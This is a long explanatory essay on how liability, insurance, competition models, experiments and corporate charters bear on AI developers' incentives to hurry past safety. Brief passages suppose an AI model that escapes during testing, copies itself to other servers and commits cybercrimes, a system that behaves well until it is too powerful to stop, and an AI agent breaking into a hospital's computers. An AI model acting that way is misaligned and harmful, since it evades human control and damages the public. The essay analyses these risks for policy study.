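There is no reliable total for what developers spend on safety, and compiling one would be hard because, as Trout notes, much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent a little over $5 billion on all its research and development in 2024. Even if all of it had gone to safety, it would have been about a twentieth of Jones's $100 billion. Research budgets have grown quickly since then, but a large part of them goes to training more capable models.

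### Customers, staff and staying alive

Companies also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on the courts. Askell and colleagues argue that customers will avoid a product they know to be dangerous, or pay less for it, and that a bad release damages the company's reputation and makes regulation more likely. A company that plans to be in business for decades should therefore invest in safety out of self-interest.

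Market pressure works well for faults that customers notice. Banks don't want chatbots that invent facts, so a developer that fixed the problem would win a lot of business. Market pressure works less well for dangers that customers can't assess. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. Customers also have no influence over an accident that happens before there is a product. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

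Unhappy customers would have less influence over a company with no rivals, because they would have nowhere else to go. But that company would also bear all of any public backlash, whereas if there were several developers, one developer's mistake would damage the reputations of the others too.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven only by profit to examine a worst case. They also say that this assumption is unrealistic, and they warn that talking about companies this way can help make it true. Employees care what their work does to the world, and skilled researchers are hard to replace, so companies have reason to take a threat to resign seriously. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic shows that some will resign. But many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to want the early release.

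Executives' wish to live should be the strongest restraint on them, since extinction would kill them too. It does protect the public when the risk is large, but it does little to deter small increases in risk that pay extremely well. Suppose the 0.1% in the earlier example were a risk of extinction. By Jones's yardstick, avoiding it is worth about $10,000 to an average American. A founder who owned 1% of the company would gain $200 million by hurrying. Even if that founder valued staying alive a thousand times as highly as the average American does, avoiding the added risk would be worth only $10 million to them.

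Founders may also be more willing to take risks than other people. In the 2025 slides, Jones returns to an earlier thought experiment, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the outset. A person who values each doubling of income equally would accept a 33% chance of death. Someone who gets less out of extra wealth would accept at most 2%. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are more like the first person.

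The same exercise suggests that the public would not necessarily want less risk than a company does. Even the cautious person would accept a risk of around 25% if AI also cut death rates in half. But that person shares fully in the longer life and higher income, and a company's decision to go ahead does not guarantee the public either benefit.

### Making it easier to sue

Several proposals in Congress would increase the threat of lawsuits against AI developers, though none is yet law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary adds that the bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn,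 a Republican, released a draft with similar rules in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Under her draft, victims would not have to show that a reasonable alternative existed if a product's design were "manifestly unreasonable".

The newest proposal is the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October). This matters because most victims of a catastrophe would have no relationship with the company. According to National Law Review, a developer would be liable when its AI caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer could presumably no longer argue that no human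 had committed the crime. The draft would leave state law in place. It could fail in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump could veto it.

Reforms like these would help with the $5 billion cyberattack, where the company can pay but might otherwise escape a judgment. They would not help with the $50 trillion catastrophe, because the company's expected loss of $1 billion already assumes that it loses every lawsuit.

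Bigger fines have a similar weakness. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a bipartisan House draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than the state laws do. A year-long violation would cost up to $365 million, less than 2% of the $20 billion that the company in the example earns by hurrying.

Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company. If backers worth another $5 trillion had to pay once the developer ran out of money, the expected penalty for hurrying would rise from $1 billion to $6 billion. That is still too little to deter it, and the backers would also need enough control over the developer to slow it down. The threat of prison might influence executives who have stopped worrying about money, but Shavell notes that criminal punishment is costly for society.

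The choice of liability rule could matter more than the size of the award. Suppose a catastrophe would lead to $1 trillion in damages, and its probability is 2% if the company waits and 2.1% if it hurries. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected liability is $20 billion if it waits and $21 billion if it hurries, so hurrying adds only $1 billion. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If waiting counts as proper care, hurrying raises the company's expected liability from zero to $21 billion, which gives it a much stronger reason to wait.

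That result depends on a court knowing what proper care is. In practice, Trout says, courts mostly compare a defendant with the best practice in its industry, and a company without rivals would set its own standard. A company that took proper care would also pay nothing towards the remaining 2% risk, which is an expected loss of $1 trillion to everyone else. Negligence rules can make a company build more safely, but they give it little reason to consider not building.

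### Making the company buy insurance

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong, but Shavell showed that this solves the problem only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the insurer could see this, and could cover the full $50 trillion at a fair price, hurrying would add $50 billion to the premium and the company would wait. If it can't, the premium is the same whether or not the company hurries, and a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one that stands to lose everything it owns. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion two decades later in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An insurer could check whether a developer keeps its models on secure servers, but it would find it much harder to tell whether managers had listened to a worried researcher.

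No insurer could cover $50 trillion. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, according to Trout, who expects them to offer not much more than $500 million in AI catastrophe cover unless the government steps in. Existing policies almost always exclude the failure of critical infrastructure.

Trout's own proposal would require only a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft otherwise would. In the running example, hurrying would add only $2 million to a fair premium on that policy, which is too little to deter anyone. The scheme therefore relies on the insurer to inspect developers and to refuse cover when necessary. Trout's model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power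 plants regularly and charges safer plants less.

The proposal deserves to be taken seriously, although Trout works for an AI insurance company that would gain from such a mandate. The company did not fund the research. He wants the developers to own the insurer jointly, because insurers owned by their customers have a good record of preventing losses. But he concedes that under a negligence rule, a single insurer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, since higher standards would expose its customers to more claims. He therefore favours strict liability, which lacks the advantage that negligence had in the example above.

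Trout acknowledges that extinction can't be insured against, but he hopes that precautions against lesser catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction. This is plausible for measures such as guarding models against theft, but less so when the danger comes from a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

A government could instead charge for the risk directly. Trout suggests that a government could act as insurer of last resort and spend the premiums on safety, and Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a charge doesn't depend on what a company could pay after a disaster, but officials would have to estimate the risk to set it, and nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten. If officials think that hurrying adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, they charge $50 billion and the company waits, but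 if they estimate 0.01 points, they charge $5 billion and the company hurries.

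## Models and experiments on competition among developers

The company in the last few examples had no rivals, but real developers do. This gives each of them another reason to hurry, since a rival may build superintelligent AI first while they spend a month on safety testing. The competition is a race if being first is so valuable that it is in a developer's interest to go faster even at added risk.

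Economists study races with small mathematical models. They specify the players, their choices and their payoffs, then look for an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a model shows what would follow if companies cared only about the payoffs it includes, so it is not evidence of how they actually behave. When two models give different results, economists can usually find the assumption responsible.

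### The first model of an AI race

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses only its level of safety, s, between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

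Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. With enmity e, it gains from doing so if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win, which is true whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore can't go above a safety level of Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), this limit is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, suggests that enmity between companies might be low because arriving first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the companies care about.

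Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams have full enmity and a maximum capability of 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, the most it can choose without losing to its rival. That lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Adding teams raises the risk further. With five, the average lead shrinks to one sixth and the chance of disaster is 83%.

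Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, points out that in this model the first success ends the race and only the winner's safety matters. An even bigger simplification is that teams choose only once. No team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down, so the model can't show whether restraint would spread.

### Few rivals or many

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

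An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose a disaster is worth −100 to a firm, winning is worth 40 if there is no disaster, and AGI carries a 20% risk of disaster whoever builds it. A firm that stays out still faces the risk from the others, so its expected result is −20. A firm that joins with a one in four chance of winning adds an expected gain of 8, which brings its result to −12. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each does better by taking part. Dziuda gave much the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school. The school adds that this may help explain why executives who warn of catastrophe also invest billions. It may also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure on each firm to keep up.

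Below the critical number of firms, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources increase the risk. In the model, a government could also make private developers more careful without taking over the industry, by running a public developer that puts safety first. This assumes that the government would still put safety first when under pressure to win.

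The weakest assumption is probably the fixed pool of resources. Developers' spending has grown enormously, partly because the race attracts investors, so a new competitor may bring new money for both speed and safety. The modeled firms also choose only once, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Working alone in 2025, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger in the competition, but if any player reaches a certain unknown level of looseness, everyone is destroyed. A player more careful than the loosest one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. In equilibrium all the players therefore choose the same level, and whether a level can last depends only on the player who most wants to win.

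Two competitors are the worst case in that model, at least when players value the prize much less than their survival. A small gain in strength often changes who wins between two players but rarely does among many. The temptation is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

The models differ on how an extra company affects the danger. In Polborn's model, it adds danger only if it is more reckless than the rest. The 2026 result looks more realistic if every developer trains its own system and any of them could go wrong, because each new developer is then another source of risk. On either view, a single developer would be safer than two, though Cotra fears that in that situation one company could overpower governments. Merging the American developers into a state project wouldn't necessarily leave a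 single developer, since China would still have its own. Polborn's opening example is a contest between two governments, the American and German atomic bomb programmes of the 1940s.

### Whether danger deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that companies won't stop racing once the danger is bad enough, as people often assume they will. In the paper's model, two players, either companies or countries, choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets the prize and the second gets almost nothing. If the AGI is misaligned, both players are ruined and each loses D.

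Suppose there is a 30% chance of ruin, in which each player loses D. A player that deploys first has a 30% chance of losing D and a 70% chance of winning the prize. A player that waits while its rival deploys has the same 30% chance of losing D, but no chance of the prize. The expected loss is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected result. A larger D expands this region because AGI must be worth more for the expected result to be positive, while the pressure to deploy first stays the same. Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster would not work as a warning, because the prize would still be there.

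Tan, who first posted the paper in December 2025, offers two remedies: sharing the prize with the loser, and making the player that deploys liable for the harm to both players (2D). In a true catastrophe, however, the liable company would be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the damages.

The argument holds only if a rival will go ahead whatever happens. Tan justifies this assumption by starting the model after the race has begun. In an earlier paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, players choose before the race begins. Mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first.

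In their September paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that danger can deter firms. They model two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment, from a complete stop up to a maximum speed. Safety research and public preparedness advance at their own steady rate. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard can grow as the technology gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

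If the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. If the hazard is high, only restraint is an equilibrium, and no government has to enforce it. Firms that are level then advance together at the pace of safety research. If one gets ahead, it eventually stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

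But the hazard may have to be very high before firms hold back. Suppose that two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed. Restraint then means growth of 10% a year, so it can be more profitable only if racing carries a hazard equivalent to at least 10% a year. At that rate, seven years of racing would carry roughly a 50% chance of disaster. A hazard of 2% a year would horrify most people, but these firms would still race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the losses to society.

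The weakest assumption here is that both firms know how much capability is safe and how quickly the danger grows beyond that point. Nobody knows this about superintelligence, so an optimistic executive could sincerely believe that the company was within safe limits long after it had exceeded them.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. If a rival learns of a firm's progress only at release, the firm can build up a lead before the rival reacts, and a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see and slow down together. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, information raises the risk because teams choose only once, so they can use it only to see whom they could overtake.

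*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, August 2026) examines firms that cannot resume once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If firms learn this slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, and it is the only one if each firm trusts its rival too little. The paper cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would favour a pause that every competitor joined. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. These answers commit neither man to anything, but they are consistent with a model in which firms would stop if they could see their rivals stopping.

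*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds that firms don't deploy early when the risk is high enough. Two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it first. When the product is unlikely to be unsafe, they may rush it out. When the risk is higher, each may wait for the other to release first, and when it is higher still, neither releases early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a developer can't withdraw a system that has escaped its control.

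These results differ because the models assume different benefits from holding back. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that holds back avoids liability for its own product, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, its rival may hold back too. Tan's model includes neither benefit. Avoiding liability would be worth nothing after an extinction, so the benefit of restraint would depend on whether rivals noticed and matched it. At present they would have trouble noticing, because so much of the work happens inside the companies. Tan's pessimism is therefore more convincing when companies are left to themselves than when they are inspected.

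### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster developers go when they race than when a common rule binds them all. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and published the paper in November. Its three developers each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard at any moment is:

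λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F is rising)] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a system of that capability at all. The second is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with speed. Accumulated safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A year of safety research at the starting rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month totals 0.12 over a year, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

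A developer that goes slower therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at that level, which is dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, so in this model racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

The next step is to work out how long takeoff lasts. If a developer spends x per cent of its computing power on capability research, and 50% gets it through takeoff in 18 months, then the number of months, T, satisfies:

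2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 50%, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. If the developer cuts research to 25%, the square root rises to about 1.41, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, for two reasons. Research has diminishing returns, so it takes four times the computing power to double the speed. The developer's stock of chips also doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

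Gan then compares a race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three developers, at the level that is best for them jointly.

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
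| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and nearly all the progress comes from the growing stock of chips. But this rule counts only what the developers stand to gain or lose, not the effects on the public, so in this scenario their own shareholders would be better off at about a quarter of the speed.

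They race anyway because of how each developer weighs a month's delay. Gan calculates how much a month must reduce the total hazard before a developer accepts it. For the three acting together, the only cost of a month is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. For a developer in a race, the threshold is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the 0.25%, and π is the share of the total stakes that goes to the winner, which Gan sets at half. κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. At its value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The first part of the formula comes to 0.75% instead of 0.25%, because each developer bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates and its two rivals bear the rest. This counts only harm to other developers, and harm to the public would be additional. The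 second part, the contest for the prize, adds 7.5%. A racing developer therefore refuses any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

The two parts reinforce each other. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33% if the contest continued but each developer had to account for all the danger it created. So prize-sharing and liability could each greatly reduce the risk even without a speed limit, if they could be made to work.

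If only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. A voluntary pledge to keep to the limit would break down, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

Gan states that all these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its short timelines. Gan assumes the size of the prize and the 50% research share, and chose κ so that racing developers would settle on that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if developers race that fast, but not that they will.

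The size of the gap depends on these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the prize is half as large and κ is unchanged, developers race at 8.4% instead of 50%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes them settle on 50%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are only 5–10%, although those estimates aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. The finding that a common rule is slower and safer than a race seems much more reliable than any particular number of months.

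### Why audits don't slow the race

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which the leading American developers promised safety controls and outside audits, and concludes that the accord won't slow the race. The model's threshold depends on the number of rivals, the size of the prize and the reward for arriving early. Audits change none of these, so a developer that passes every audit gains as much from an extra month's lead as it did before.

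Audits can still make development safer by getting companies to do more safety research, but part of that gain is lost because developers can speed up when delaying a less dangerous system prevents less harm. Suppose audits pushed every developer to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%. Racing developers would take computing power from their customers to do this and to raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Combining the same 25% for safety with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

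Developers also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. If they learn 25% more from each month of research, the chance of catastrophe would drop to 63% at their old speed, but it drops only to 66% because they go faster.

A reduction from 75% to 53.6% would still be a huge achievement. The model also leaves out much of what an audit does in practice, such as finding a dangerous flaw before release, and Gan doesn't claim to measure how well the accord's controls work. The result is about audits that leave companies free to choose their own pace, whereas an auditor with the power to hold back an AI system until it passed would impose a kind of speed limit.

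Gan finds one other policy that would slow developers as much as the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would share the danger of each advance. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

A common speed limit on AI development would probably need government backing, even if private companies continued to do the research. A developer could improve its chance of winning the race by secretly breaking the limit, so someone would have to inspect every developer. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also breach competition law.

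### A race game with people

None of these models involves a real person making a decision. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online through the research platform Prolific and put them in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with the other's. The rules were:

- In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5.
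- Two Safe players earned 1 unit each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.
- A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finished behind faced no setback.

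In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn about 61 each with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with a maximum of 60% and 7 with a maximum of 90%. Mutual safety is far better in the two riskier versions, but it is fragile because a single Unsafe move against someone who always plays Safe wins the whole prize. With the 60% maximum, the risk of losing the prize through that move is less than 7%.

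The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data from 338 participants didn't support them. People were no less likely to choose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their play either. (The researchers added the 10% version later.)

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the experiment's accompanying theoretical model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In its main version, players choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% of the time when it is 90%. The experiment's participants showed no such drop, contrary to what one would expect if danger deterred racing. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the participants' behaviour more closely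 only by assuming that people copy success weakly and often try something else.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. When the race was level, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

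The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, as the paper's title claims, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. All of these patterns came from exploratory analysis, where chance findings are more likely. The researchers also caution that the patterns are associations rather than causal effects, because each player's choice depends on everything that has happened so far. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development.

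### The same game with language models

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, a larger group that included both researchers, repeated the game with language models as the players. They collected 60 player records for each of seven models under the original two-player rules. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%). GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

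Although the averages were similar, human players varied widely, while most of the models stuck to a few patterns. In games with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading, as a player afraid of falling behind might. When the prompt described its executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed.

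The group's own checks are a good reason not to read much into these results. They tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. It never played Unsafe when the game was presented as a technology race, but it did so up to about a third of the time under other stories with identical rules. The larger models may well have understood the game better, but the group didn't give them the same test.

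### From players to executives

The participants in the human experiment played for a small reward, and nearly half came from South Africa. A developer's chief executive has billions of dollars and a reputation at stake, has lawyers and a board, and knows the rival executives personally. The 56% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a real company would cut corners.

The biggest difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would endanger others to win, which critics of private development fear. It doesn't test Tan's or Gan's argument either, because both concern a catastrophe that everyone shares. A version in which one player's setback also wiped out the other's earnings would come much closer to testing these claims.

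A game like this can separate the effects of competition from those of the competitors' character. If ordinary people match a rival's unsafe moves whether or not they like taking risks, appointing more cautious executives would solve only part of the problem. Public officials running a national AI project might respond in the same way to reports that a foreign project was neglecting safety. Researchers could test whether the rival's behaviour is the cause by pairing people with scripted opponents and randomly choosing which opponents play Unsafe.

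## Whether company charters and boards can restrain the profit motive

The threat of lawsuits doesn't make developers careful enough, and competition pushes them to hurry. Some founders expected this and gave a charity, a trust or independent directors power over the company, hoping these overseers would refuse profits that weren't worth the danger.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and to keep their work out of weapons. They then negotiated for years for more legal independence. One idea was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

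DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set their terms before taking most of their outside money, so investors had to accept those terms or not invest.

### OpenAI's charity and its profit cap

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. It had no shareholders who could profit from rushing development, but it also couldn't sell shares to raise money. Donations couldn't pay for the computers that frontier AI turned out to need, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in the new arm.

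OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion. Later investors had lower caps, and anything above the caps would go to the charity.

A cap on investors' returns limits a company's gains much as bankruptcy limits its losses. Once investors have reached the cap, another $20 billion from an early release is worth nothing to them. But a hundredfold cap is so high that it would hardly matter for years, and an investor whose stake has grown tenfold has the same reasons to hurry as any other shareholder. OpenAI also reportedly agreed in 2023 to raise its caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

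### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and no investor could outvote them. Yet Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

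More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Investors also wanted Altman back. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The board legally controlled the company, but the company was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's computers.

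Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 is limited evidence about whether a board can put safety first. An independent review concluded that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the breakdown in trust can't be fully separated from safety. The directors also explained their decision very poorly. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had named a dangerous model and asked for three more months of testing.

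### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit arm with a public benefit corporation, the form that Anthropic already had. This is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance three things:

1. the financial interests of shareholders;
2. the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
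3. the public benefit named in the company's charter.

Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set their relative weight. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

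The company in the earlier example could earn $20 billion by hurrying, at an expected cost to the public of $50 billion. Its directors could lawfully wait, and shareholders would have a hard time suing them for it. The directors could probably also lawfully hurry, if they had studied the risk and concluded that the benefits were worth it. This corporate form therefore protects directors who want to be careful but puts little pressure on those who don't. The extra protection is also smaller than it may seem, because even ordinary Delaware directors have a lot of freedom to turn down a profit.

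Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. People living under the risk can't, because directors owe them no duty that a court would enforce. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. A stock market listing therefore makes the duty much easier to enforce, at least for a campaign group with a wealthy donor.

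The company must send shareholders a report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it needn't publish the report. If the board proposes it, shareholders can also drop the company's public benefit status by a simple majority vote. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 but had given up the status by May 2024.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court, because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. After more than a year of review they agreed not to object to a revised plan, on these conditions among others:

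- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the company.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
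- The foundation gives the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any limit on its powers.

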